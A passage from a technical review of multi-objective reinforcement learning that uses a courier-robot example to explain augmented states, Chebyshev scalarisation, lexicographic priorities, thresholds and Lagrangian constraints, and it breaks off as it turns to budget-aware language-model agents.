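An agent that tracks its totals can do better than one that only counts steps. If it always adds the next reward to whichever discounted total is smaller, the gap between the two totals shrinks towards zero whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent ends with (15, 15), which has a utility of 15 instead of 14.2.

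### The augmented state

The usual remedy is to make past rewards part of the state. The *augmented state*, a term that Vamplew and Foale trace to Geibel (2006), combines the environment's state with the discounted rewards collected so far in the episode:

$$s_t^A = \big(s_t,\, \mathbf{R}_t^{\text{acc}}\big), \qquad \mathbf{R}_t^{\text{acc}} = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \mathbf{R}_i$$

The agent's final utility depends only on its total return, so the agent needs no other details of its history to compute that utility. Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, explain how this turns ESR into an ordinary problem. The agent gets zero reward at every step except the last, when it gets the utility of its total return. With this single reward and the larger state, the Bellman equation holds again.

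Rewards that arrive only at the end make learning slow. For tasks without discounting, Kim and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, $u(\mathbf{R}^{\text{acc}}_t + \mathbf{R}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}^{\text{acc}}_t)$. These rewards always sum to the final utility. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the agent receives 0 for a first reward vector of (4, 0). It then receives 4 if the next vector is (0, 4), but 0 if it is another (4, 0).

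With discounting, the agent may also need to know the current step, because a reward of 3 at step $t$ adds only $3\gamma^t$ to the total. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) address this with a running total called *stock*, an idea from Bäuerle and Ott's (2011) work on financial-style risk. At each step the agent adds the new reward to the stock and divides the result by $\gamma$, which keeps past rewards in the same units as the next one. If multiplying all totals by the same positive number never changes which outcome is better, as with the smaller-total function, the agent doesn't need to count steps.

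The main drawback is the size of the new state space. Suppose each objective gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step for 100 steps, and the agent rounds its totals to whole numbers. Each original state then becomes about 10,000 states with two objectives and about 10 billion with five.

Some problems don't need the augmented state. Vamplew and Foale list tasks that give rewards only on the final step, since the total before then is always zero, and fully deterministic environments. But even in a deterministic environment, a policy based on the state alone may not be enough. In White's environment, for example, the agent keeps returning to the same state with different totals. A sequence of actions fixed in advance would be enough there, because nothing unexpected can happen.

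### Rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale's main finding is a drawback of augmented states that earlier work had overlooked. An agent that uses one must still see rewards after it has finished learning, to keep its totals up to date, whereas an ordinary agent no longer needs them.

This makes no difference in a video game or in online trading, where the software that calculates rewards is still available. For robots it can be a serious obstacle. Vamplew and Foale cite research in which robots learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. Their rewards were calculated using thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers, which an ordinary robot doesn't need after training. A simulator may also calculate rewards from internal variables that nobody can measure on the real machine. Even if a robot has the reward sensors installed, it can no longer follow its policy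 if they fail, although it can still sense its surroundings.

They propose training a model to predict the rewards. This should be easier than the better-known task of learning a reward function from human preferences, because the true rewards are available as examples during training. But a model that predicts average rewards can mislead the agent. In a second example, the agent can start with the random step from before or take a safe route that always ends with (3, 3). If it sees the rewards, the random step is better, because the agent can always equalize its totals and score 4.

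Suppose the agent learns that policy and then has to rely on the model's predictions. The model predicts (2, 2), the average of the first reward, whether the true reward was (4, 0) or (0, 4). The agent never saw a total of (2, 2) in training and cannot tell which reward it lacks. It guesses wrong half the time and scores 2 on average, so the safe route, which scores 3, is now better. Vamplew and Foale conclude that if rewards will be unavailable later, the agent should train on the model's predictions from the start.

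Their evidence is two constructed examples, with no test on a real system, but the logic is hard to dispute. How often the problem arises depends on what the agent can observe. A courier robot that counts its own parcels and reads its battery already has both totals. SER is also less demanding because a learned model is already part of the method. Vamplew and Foale point to earlier work that recommended tracking expected rewards when training for SER in environments with random rewards.

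### Planning and learning for ESR

Only the per-step criterion needs no special algorithm, because the designer can apply the utility function to the rewards at each step and train an ordinary agent on the result.

For ESR, Peng, Tian and Fain extend the Bellman equation to include the accumulated reward and the number of steps left, $k$:

$$V^*(s, \mathbf{R}^{\text{acc}}, k) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\; V^*\big(s',\, \mathbf{R}^{\text{acc}} + \gamma^{T-k}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\, k-1\big)$$

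Here $T$ is the length of the episode. When no steps remain, the value is the utility of the total. The algorithm, reward-aware value iteration, works backwards from that point and rounds each total down to a multiple of a step size $\alpha$. If small changes in the totals cause only small changes in utility, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees a policy as close to the best as the user likes. The running time grows with the square of the number of states but exponentially with the number of objectives. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always gives the same reward, although the next state may be random.

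The guarantee requires a lot of computation. For the smaller of two totals over 100 steps, an error of at most 1 requires $\alpha = 0.005$, or about 400 million combinations of totals for every state. Peng, Tian and Fain used $\alpha = 1$ in their experiments. A simulated taxi had 100 steps to serve several queues of passengers. With five queues and utility equal to the smallest total, their algorithm averaged 1.7 and all four competing methods scored 0. With only two queues, it scored 3.0, while a simple method that switched between the best policies for each queue at fixed intervals scored about 4.1. An exact planner would have scored at least as high as the simple method, so the approximation seems to have lowered the algorithm's score.

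This algorithm needs a model of the environment, although Peng, Tian and Fain also describe a version that learns the model first. Other methods learn directly from experience. An earlier one, EUPG, runs an episode, calculates its utility and makes every action in it more or less likely based on that utility, so good and bad actions in the same episode get equal credit. Another, MOCAC, estimates the probabilities of different returns, but the number of returns it must track grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

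Peng, Pauwels and Baier train two networks instead. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates the expected final utility from a given state and accumulated reward. After an episode, the algorithm averages the critic's estimates for the later steps and subtracts its estimate for the current one. If the difference is positive, the outcome was better than expected, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. The method beat EUPG and MOCAC on two small test problems. In one, an agent moves along two parallel rails that give rewards for different objectives, and it loses a little of both rewards whenever it switches rails. Peng, Pauwels and Baier prove that their updates point in the right direction on average, but not that the agent will find the best policy.

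Ávila Pires and colleagues learn the full distribution of returns, with stock as part of the state, and prove when this leads to an optimal policy. They also train a single agent that can reach various requested scores in the video game Pong, and they set the target score by changing the agent's starting stock.

### Algorithms for SER and for both levels

Before optimising SER, a designer should check that a best policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto notes that for some utility functions there is none, even with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the courier's owner counts only deliveries but gives a score of zero if the average energy saved is zero. Running A with probability 0.9 scores 9, and running it with probability 0.99 scores 9.9, but always running A scores 0. Any policy that mixes A and B can be improved by running A more often, but no policy is best because utility drops suddenly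 to 0 when the probability of A reaches 1.

With smoother functions, SER is easier to optimise. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) apply the chain rule from calculus:

$$\nabla u(\mathbf{V}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla V_i$$

A separate critic estimates each objective's value $V_i$, and the agent improves a weighted sum whose weights are the derivatives of $u$. These weights shift as the agent's average returns change. For a related algorithm that learns a model of the environment, the average shortfall from the best policy provably shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so halving it takes about four times as much experience. The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, much more slowly than Peng, Tian and Fain's bound for ESR.

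Kim and colleagues treat SER and ESR as special cases of one formula, $g\big(E[f(\mathbf{G})]\big)$. The function $f$ gives each episode one or more scores, and $g$ combines their averages. The formula reduces to SER if $f$ leaves the return unchanged, and to ESR if $g$ adds up the averages. Their algorithm, AETDICE, learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It uses the augmented state to handle $f$, then optimises how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The average scores are linear in these frequencies, so if $g$ is concave, the optimisation problem is convex and any local optimum is also a global one. This holds for any smooth $f$, but the guarantee does not extend to the neural networks that approximate the solution.

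In a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers, the agents behaved as expected from the definitions. The ESR agent served both groups in every episode, while the SER agent served one group in some episodes and the other group in the rest. After three trips for the first group, the ESR agent switched to the second, but the SER agent kept serving the first.

Kim and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker to travel as far as possible for the effort it used. One version saved energy by crouching and fell in 21.3% of episodes. Adding a utility for staying upright cut this to 1.7%. Because the two utilities were simply added, this is an ESR problem by the paper's classification. A four-legged robot with rewards for moving in two directions is a better test case for the combined formula. The episode-level utility rewarded specialising in one direction, while the average-level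 function rewarded balance. The trained robot kept to one direction in each episode but covered both across episodes, and it scored higher on the combined objective than agents trained on a weighted sum, SER or ESR alone.

AETDICE partly achieves the combination of timescales that Mertens and colleagues call for, but its recorded episodes must cover the relevant combinations of state, action and accumulated reward. Each added objective increases the number of these combinations. Where data is sparse, the algorithm stays close to the recorded behaviour, so it may miss a better policy that nobody has tried.

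## Measuring distance from an ideal point

The courier's owner who judges by the worse objective is using a simple case of *Chebyshev scalarisation*, also spelled Tchebycheff. The general version sets an ideal value for each objective and scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from those values. Roijers and colleagues write it as

$$u(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = -\max_i\, w_i\,|p_i - V_i^\pi| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i^\pi|$$

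Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the ideal point, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights and $\epsilon$ a small positive number. The minus signs give smaller shortfalls a higher score.

The ideal point combines the best available value of each objective, so usually no single policy reaches it. For the courier it is (10, 10), because A makes ten deliveries and B saves ten units of energy. With weights of 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the four policies score as follows.

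| Policy | Value | Shortfalls | Largest weighted shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 and 10 | 5 | −5.05 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10 and 0 | 5 | −5.05 |
| C | (4, 4) | 6 and 6 | 3 | −3.06 |
| D | (3, 3) | 7 and 7 | 3.5 | −3.57 |

C wins, although it could not win under any weighted sum. If we ignore the small correction, C wins whenever the weight on deliveries is between 0.375 and 0.625. A wins above that range and B below it.

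The second term breaks ties. Without it, policies worth (10, 0) and (9, 0) would both score −5, because both fall ten units short on energy. With it, they score −5.05 and −5.055, so the extra delivery raises the score and the function is strictly increasing. But the second term is itself a weighted sum, so a large $\epsilon$ would bring back the limitation of weighted sums. In this example, A and B would score higher than C if $\epsilon$ exceeded 2.

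### Why any policy on the front can win

Suppose the robot had a fifth policy, worth (7, 2). No other policy dominates it, but it lies behind the straight line from A to B, so it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. It falls short of the ideal point by 3 on deliveries and 8 on energy. Weights of 8/11 for deliveries and 3/11 for energy make both weighted shortfalls about 2.2. With these weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 2.7 for A, 4.4 for C and 7.3 for B, so minimizing it selects the new policy.

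The same method works for any policy on the front. If the weights are inversely proportional to the policy's shortfalls, all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Another policy can match that score only if it is at least as good on every objective. Since nothing dominates a policy on the front, the other policy must then have exactly the same values. A small enough correction term doesn't change this result.

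The method requires every shortfall to be above zero, but A's shortfall on deliveries is zero. Qiu and colleagues therefore place the ideal point slightly beyond the best value of each objective.

They also point out that, for users who accept random policies, Chebyshev scalarisation can single out any mixture of A and B, which a weighted sum cannot do. Each mixture has its own weight. If the weight on deliveries is $w$, the best mixture runs A with probability $w$, so a weight of 0.6 gives an average of six deliveries and four units of energy saved. The probability equals the weight only because the mixtures lie on a straight line and both objectives have the same range.

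### Scoring policies and scoring actions

All of this assumes a choice among complete policies, but a learning agent has no list of policies to choose from and builds its own one action at a time.

Applying the formula to each step's reward doesn't work, because the steps' scores don't add up to the score of the total reward. Roijers and colleagues give an example with an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and no discounting. Two steps give rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). Their sum is (3, 3), which scores 0, the best possible score. Scored separately, each step falls 3 short on one objective and scores −1.515, for a total of −3.03.

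A common alternative builds on *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from taking each action in each state. These estimates are called *action values*. The multi-objective version stores a vector of action values for each state and action, with one value per objective, and takes the action whose vector has the best Chebyshev score. This applies the score to estimated sums of rewards, but it still isn't the same as scoring whole policies.

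Suppose the ideal point is (10, 10) and both weights are 0.5. The courier can spend the day on a mixed round worth (5, 5), or it can make six deliveries in the morning, saving no energy, and then choose between an afternoon worth (3, 3) and one worth (0, 7). Judging the afternoon alone, the courier would choose (3, 3), because its largest weighted shortfall is 3.5, compared with 5 for (0, 7). The busy morning therefore seems to lead to a total of (9, 3), with a shortfall of 3.5, so the courier chooses the mixed round, with a shortfall of 2.5. But the busy morning followed by (0, 7) would have given (6, 7), which dominates (5, 5).

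The robot makes the wrong choice in the afternoon because it ignores the morning's deliveries. An augmented state would correct this. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar failure with random transitions and a different nonlinear rule, which sets a threshold for one objective. The agent in that case also learns a policy that another policy dominates.

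Some algorithms do optimise the score of the whole policy. Roijers and colleagues describe a planning method by Perny and Weng (2010) that can find any policy on the front, given a complete model of the environment. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm learns from experience instead. It trains a policy on a weighted sum of the objectives, raises the weight of the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, and repeats. It also trains a separate policy for each objective to estimate the ideal point. In the courier example, it would switch back and forth between A and B, and its final policy, a mixture of all those it has tried, would choose each about half the time. Halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. In another version, the agent explores only once, then computes policies for any number of weight settings.

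These guarantees cover only stochastic policies, so they don't help an owner who needs C every day. Qiu and colleagues leave open the question of an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies.

### Deep Sea Treasure and Four-Room

Shah and Jeewa tested how much of the theoretical advantage remains when an agent has to learn. They first used the submarine game Deep Sea Treasure, one of the field's most widely used problems. On the standard map, the ten treasures are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124, and reaching them takes 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 moves. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the nearest treasure gives a return of (1, −1) and the farthest gives (18.61, −8.64).

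Shah and Jeewa trained multi-objective Q-learning with both utility functions, using the same 11 weight settings for each, and averaged the results over ten trials. They compared this method with Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights because it keeps a set of undominated vectors for each action.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
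| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Chebyshev scalarisation found the two extremes and one more solution, which varied between runs. The spacing of the weights explains part of this result. Shah and Jeewa set the ideal point 4 above the best value of each objective. With that ideal point, applying the formula to whole policies would select only five different treasures across the 11 weight settings. Choosing action by action may account for the rest, but training was also unstable. With both kinds of utility function, the agents found solutions and later lost them.

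The hypervolumes are close because of the reference point, (0, −50). From there, the farthest treasure alone contributes about 770.

Pareto Q-learning also settled sooner, after about 60,000 steps instead of 150,000. The one solution it missed, (6.78, −7.46), is the treasure worth 24. Missing it probably isn't a real failure, because the treasure worth 16 dominates it, giving 6.89 after discounting and taking four fewer moves.

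In Four-Room, the shape-collecting task, the weighted sum had a higher hypervolume and more solutions than Chebyshev. The paper's text gives 14 solutions for the weighted sum and 11 for Chebyshev, while its table gives 12 and 9. The weighted sum mostly found policies that collected many red circles. Chebyshev tended to find policies that collected a balance of green triangles and blue squares, but it had difficulty scoring highly on all three objectives together.

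Shah and Jeewa suggest that the front may not be concave everywhere. That would help the weighted sum, but it doesn't explain why Chebyshev did worse, since in theory it can reach every part of any front. The learning method is more likely to be the cause. Pareto Q-learning couldn't be used as a check because Four-Room has too many state-action combinations for it. All three methods are *tabular*, meaning they store a separate entry for each combination, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

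### Smoothing the maximum

Chebyshev scalarisation is also difficult to use with neural networks. They learn by following a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network improves the score fastest, and the maximum in the formula can make this direction change abruptly. Suppose the courier's current policy is worth (5, 4), with weights of 0.5 each and an ideal point of (10, 10). Energy has the larger weighted shortfall, 3 against 2.5, so the gradient depends only on energy, apart from the tiny correction. If the next update leads to (4, 5), the gradient switches to deliveries. Training can alternate like this for a long time.

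Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. When more is better, their function is

$$u_\mu(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(p_i - V_i^\pi)}{\mu}\right)$$

The exponentials let the largest weighted shortfall dominate the sum, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. A larger $\mu$ gives more smoothing. With equal weights, each objective's share of the gradient is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials. At (5, 4) with $\mu = 1$, deliveries get 38% and energy 62%, and at (4, 5) these shares swap. With $\mu = 0.1$ the shares are about 1% and 99%, so the swap is almost as abrupt as in the original function. With $\mu = 10$ they are nearly equal.

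The smooth score differs from the exact one by at most $\mu \log m$ for $m$ objectives, or 0.69 for two objectives with $\mu = 1$. Every shortfall contributes to the sum, so (10, 0) scores better than (9, 0) without a correction term.

Too much smoothing brings back the problem with weighted sums. With equal weights, C is the courier's best policy only while $\mu$ is below about 6.1. At $\mu = 10$, A and B beat it. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the function can reach the whole front if $\mu$ is below a limit that depends on the problem. If the front bulges outwards everywhere, any $\mu$ works. Qiu and colleagues prove that such a limit also exists for deterministic policies.

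Smoothing also speeds up optimisation. For convex problems, making the error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many steps with the exact maximum, but only about ten times as many with the smooth version. This guarantee doesn't cover neural network training, which isn't convex, but Lin and colleagues' experiments also favour smoothing. They trained one network to do three tasks, including depth estimation, on indoor photographs and compared it with a separate network for each task. On average, exact Chebyshev performed 5.7% worse than the separate networks, and smooth Chebyshev performed 8.5% better. None of their tests involved reinforcement learning, and no single $\mu$ was best across their five engineering problems.

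### Adjusting the smoothing during training

In reinforcement learning, the best amount of smoothing may change as the agent improves. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) adjusts it automatically with an algorithm called PASTA. Smoothing starts high, at $\mu = 10$, and falls towards 0.05, so training begins with something like a weighted sum and gradually approaches the exact maximum. PASTA also compares pairs of objectives' gradients and raises $\mu$ again if more than 40% of the pairs it checks point in conflicting directions. At 70%, for example, the target for $\mu$ is halfway between its scheduled value and a fixed maximum.

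The main experiment trained a wheeled robot to search for objects while limiting its exposure and exploring the area. The robot learned in simulation and then ran outdoors, among trees and on muddy ground. PASTA had an average hypervolume of 0.291 across eight weight settings with five training runs each, compared with 0.199 for the weighted sum, 0.122 for exact Chebyshev and 0.200 for the best fixed smoothing.

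Most of this gain doesn't come from adjusting $\mu$. When Murillo-González and colleagues fixed $\mu$ at 5 and kept the rest of PASTA, the hypervolume was 0.290. When they kept the falling schedule but ignored conflicts, it was 0.295. Removing a separate step, which cancels the part of one objective's gradient that works against another's, cut the hypervolume to 0.187. They argue that a fixed $\mu$ of 5 gave the worst result for some weight settings, and that the adaptive version saves designers from searching for a good value. This is a reasonable argument that adapting $\mu$ is convenient, but weak evidence that it improves the policies.

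PASTA doesn't directly maximise the smooth Chebyshev score either. The shares from the formula determine which objectives the critic learns to predict most accurately, while the actor adds up the objectives' gradients without weighting them. This may be why the robot sometimes followed its owner's priorities only loosely. With 70% of the weight on stealth, PASTA scored 265 for stealth, while an agent with ordinary smoothing at $\mu = 5$ scored 303. PASTA scored 50 for searching against the other agent's 20, and a more balanced result like this does well on hypervolume even if the owner cares mostly about stealth.

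Murillo-González and colleagues also flew a small drone across the paths of two others, which sometimes reversed direction at random. It reached 52 of 57 goals without a crash. The drones flew at different heights to protect the hardware, so the researchers counted crashes from the drones' positions as seen from above. In another task, three drones had to cross an arena in a triangle. Only PASTA's drones kept the formation, but they narrowly missed the target, which drones trained with other methods reached.

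## Strict priorities, thresholds and constraints

Weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarisation need weights, and some owners can't supply them. They may still know which objective matters more, or how much of an objective is enough. The courier's owner might put deliveries first, or want three deliveries a day and then to save as much energy as possible. Four rules turn such statements into a ranking without an exchange rate between deliveries and energy.

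*Lexicographic order* ranks policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary does with the letters of words. If deliveries come first, A wins with 10 and its zero for energy is ignored, whereas B wins if energy comes first.

*Thresholded lexicographic order* adds a level beyond which more of an objective no longer counts. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give every objective except the last a threshold $\tau_i$ and cut higher values down to it. With two objectives, policy $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ when

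$$\min(V_1^{\pi}, \tau_1) > \min(V_1^{\pi'}, \tau_1), \quad\text{or the two are equal and}\quad V_2^{\pi} > V_2^{\pi'}.$$

With a threshold of three deliveries, A, C and D all count as 3 and B counts as 0. C then wins the three-way tie on energy, with 4 against 3 for D and 0 for A.

A user can also state the requirement as *slack*, the amount they would give up from the best achievable value. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes with one who accepts a trip 20% slower than the fastest possible. In the courier example, a slack of six deliveries allows A and C, and C is chosen because it does better on energy. A slack of five allows only A.

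*Counting satisfied targets* sets a target for every objective and scores a policy by how many it meets. If the targets are three deliveries and three units of energy, C and D score 2, while A and B score 1. C and D tie even though C dominates D, so the designer needs another rule to break ties.

*Constrained optimisation* maximises one objective subject to limits on the others. If the goal is to save as much energy as possible while making at least three deliveries, B fails the delivery requirement and C saves the most energy of the remaining options.

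The rules with targets all accept C here, but they disagree if the owner asks for 12 deliveries, which no policy can make.

| Rule | Asking for 3 deliveries | Asking for 12 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded order, then energy | C | A |
| Count, with 3 units of energy as the other target | C or D | B, C or D |
| Most energy subject to the limit | C | no policy qualifies |

### Near misses and tiny gains

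Suppose the robot had another policy that averaged 9.9 deliveries and nine units of energy saved. Strict priority on deliveries would still pick A, giving up nine units of energy for a tenth of a delivery. Energy matters only when two policies tie exactly on deliveries, which is rare for averages over random days. When values can vary continuously, no single-number utility function can reproduce this ordering.

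A threshold removes the problem only above the threshold. If the robot could choose only between A and a policy worth (2.9, 10), an owner with a threshold of three deliveries would get A and lose ten units of energy because the alternative fell a tenth of a delivery short.

The thresholded order accounts for the size of a miss, which is why it picks A when the target is 12, but counting the targets met does not. With targets of five and five, C scores 0, the same as a robot that makes no deliveries and saves no energy, while A and B score 1. A hard constraint also ignores the size of a miss, so it rejects 2.9 deliveries just as it rejects zero. That is right for a parcel that has to catch a train, where a near miss is worth nothing, but it seems wrong for most daily rounds.

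A target can also apply to each day's result or to the average over many days. If both targets are three, the daily coin toss between A and B meets both on average but only one on any given day.

### Narrowing the choice of actions

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) introduced the standard way to learn a priority order. It gives the example of a donkey halfway between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. It can't bear to lose either, so it stays put and starves. The proposed compromise is for the donkey to eat enough to survive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible.

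The agent learns a separate action value for each objective. In each state, it keeps only the actions with the highest value on the most important objective, then narrows these down using the next objective, and so on. If an objective has a threshold, the agent first lowers any values above the threshold to the threshold. When it estimates the value of a later state, it assumes it will narrow its choices there in the same way.

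Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add slack to this procedure by letting the agent keep every action whose value is within $\tau$ of the best. The 1998 method is the case $\tau = 0$. Some slack is necessary because learned values are never exact. Two actions that are equally good for deliveries might have estimates of 5.01 and 4.99, and an agent without slack would take the first however much energy it wasted.

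Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy if it keeps trying every action and the slack is smaller than any nonzero difference between two actions' values. Designers usually can't know that difference in advance. For larger slack, the guarantee is only that the eventual loss on the most important objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a slack of 0.1, this bound is 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$, because the agent can give up a little at every step.

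Skalse and colleagues tested the approach with safety as the top priority. In one task, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The agent that narrowed its actions was the safest agent tested, but it earned no reward for reaching the goal. In another task, a car had to cross a busy junction. Agents trained with every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully because the agent improves the second objective when the first is too hard, though an engineer who had put safety first would probably disagree.

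Thresholds can also lead an agent to ignore its second objective or never achieve its first. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze in which the agent should reach a goal and, subject to that, avoid bad tiles. The goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. With a threshold of 0.7 and $\gamma = 0.9$, Gabor and colleagues' method caps the value of the last move at 0.7, then discounts it, so the move before has a value of only 0.63. Every earlier move also falls below the threshold, so the agent keeps putting the goal ahead of avoiding bad tiles and takes the quickest route, which crosses them. Without discounting, every move has a value of 0.7 as long as the goal remains reachable, so the agent can keep moving around on clean tiles forever without reaching it.

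Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold and alters each update so that it doesn't conflict with higher-ranked objectives. On this kind of maze, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. On a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 did. The older method fails on both mazes, but the mazes are small and the new method is still unreliable.

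### Space Traders

Narrowing actions can also go wrong when the environment is random. In *Space Traders*, the test problem in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, a ship flies to another planet and back. The owner wants the shortest average time that still gives at least an 88% chance of completing the trip. The table gives the chance of surviving each leg and its average duration.

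| Leg | Indirect | Direct | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 100%, 12 | 90%, 5.5 | 85%, 0 |
| Return | 100%, 10 | 90%, 7.9 | 85%, 0 |

On the return leg, the direct and indirect routes both have more than an 88% chance of success, so the agent picks the direct one because it is faster. It must then take the indirect route on the outward leg, since any other would bring the overall chance below 88%. The trip has a 90% chance of success and takes 19.9 units of time on average. Flying direct on the way out and indirect on the way back has the same chance of success but takes only 14.5 units.

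Adding the accumulated reward to the state doesn't help, because every ship that survives the direct outward flight arrives with the same accumulated reward, regardless of the 10% that were lost. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) explains that the right choice also depends on what happens in other runs, which is the usual difficulty with SER.

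Ding and colleagues also examine errors in the learned values. With a single reward, a small error can only lead the agent to an action that is nearly as good, but with a threshold it can lead to a very different outcome. If the agent estimated the 14.5-unit trip's chance of success at 87% instead of 90%, it would reject that trip. The only other policy that meets the target without flying direct on the way home takes 22 units.

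### The Lagrange multiplier

For constrained problems, the usual approach is to turn each limit into a term in the score. If the courier has to average at least three deliveries and otherwise save energy, the *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_{\text{energy}}^{\pi} + \lambda\,\big(V_{\text{deliveries}}^{\pi} - 3\big).$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, which can't be negative, is the price of missing the limit by one delivery. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is a weighted sum plus a constant, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it. Training then adjusts the price:

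$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(3 - V_{\text{deliveries}}^{\pi})\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size. Training raises the weight on deliveries while the robot makes too few and lowers it while the robot makes more than enough, so the owner chooses the limit rather than the weight.

The policies score $7\lambda$ for A, $10 - 3\lambda$ for B, $4 + \lambda$ for C and 3 for D. B scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1, and A when it is above. C never scores highest, for the same reason that no weighted sum selects it. With $\beta = 0.1$, each round of B raises $\lambda$ by 0.3 and each round of A lowers it by 0.7. Over time the robot therefore runs B in seven rounds out of ten and A in three. This mixture averages three deliveries, which meets the limit exactly, and saves seven units of energy, compared with four for C.

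*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this method gives the best value achievable within the limits, provided policies may be random and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The method finds the highest Lagrangian score of any policy for each setting of the Lagrange multipliers, then chooses the setting that makes this score lowest. For the courier, the resulting score and the best achievable value are both 7. If the owner allows only the four deterministic policies, the best achievable value is C's 4, and the proof no longer applies.

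*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that every optimal policy for the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian there may not solve the constrained problem. At $\lambda = 1$, A, B and all their mixtures tie, as they do under equal weights, so the designer has to save policies from different rounds and mix them in the right proportions.

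A mixture also does better in Space Traders. Taking the indirect route both ways in 20% of trips, and teleporting out and taking the indirect route home in the rest, gives an exactly 88% chance of success and an average time of 11.2. The best deterministic policy takes 14.5 and, like C, is not optimal under any linear weighting of the objectives.

Skalse and colleagues use multipliers for strict priorities too. Their agent improves the most important objective, then treats the level it has reached as a limit while it works on the next. In practice it does both at once, at different speeds. On the grid with unsafe squares, these agents were about as safe as most of the constrained ones and earned more reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that designers must specify a required level of safety to use a constraint, whereas a priority suits those who want as much safety as possible and don't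 know how much that is.

A limit on the average may also be the wrong limit. The courier's best mixture leaves customers without deliveries on 70% of days. The owner can instead limit the share of bad days, for example by allowing fewer than three deliveries on at most 5% of days. The robot would then run C on 95% of days and B on the rest, saving 4.3 units on average. The multiplier is now a fixed penalty for each bad day. B and C score the same when the penalty is 6, and C scores highest when it is slightly larger. This is possible because the penalty depends on each day's result, so the score is no longer a weighted sum of the objectives.

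Such a penalty counts missed targets, so the agent can learn it as an ESR problem if its state includes the rewards received so far. Counts based on averages are harder to learn because the score stays flat until a policy crosses a target, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement. Replacing the step with a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, can help.

### Eleven rewards for keeping to a budget

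Language models that act as agents face this kind of limit when a user caps the resources they may use on a task. The cap may apply to *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models under a length constraint and argue that fixed penalties need delicate tuning and can conflict with the task. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compare fixed and learned penalties, but they did not include LACONIC.

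They trained two sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, the agent completes errands by writing code, with a budget for tokens, calls to the apps or steps. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid with a budget for turns. They trained a separate agent for each of the eight combinations of model and type of budget, using six budget sizes drawn at random. The agent sees its total and remaining budget after every turn, which works like an augmented state.

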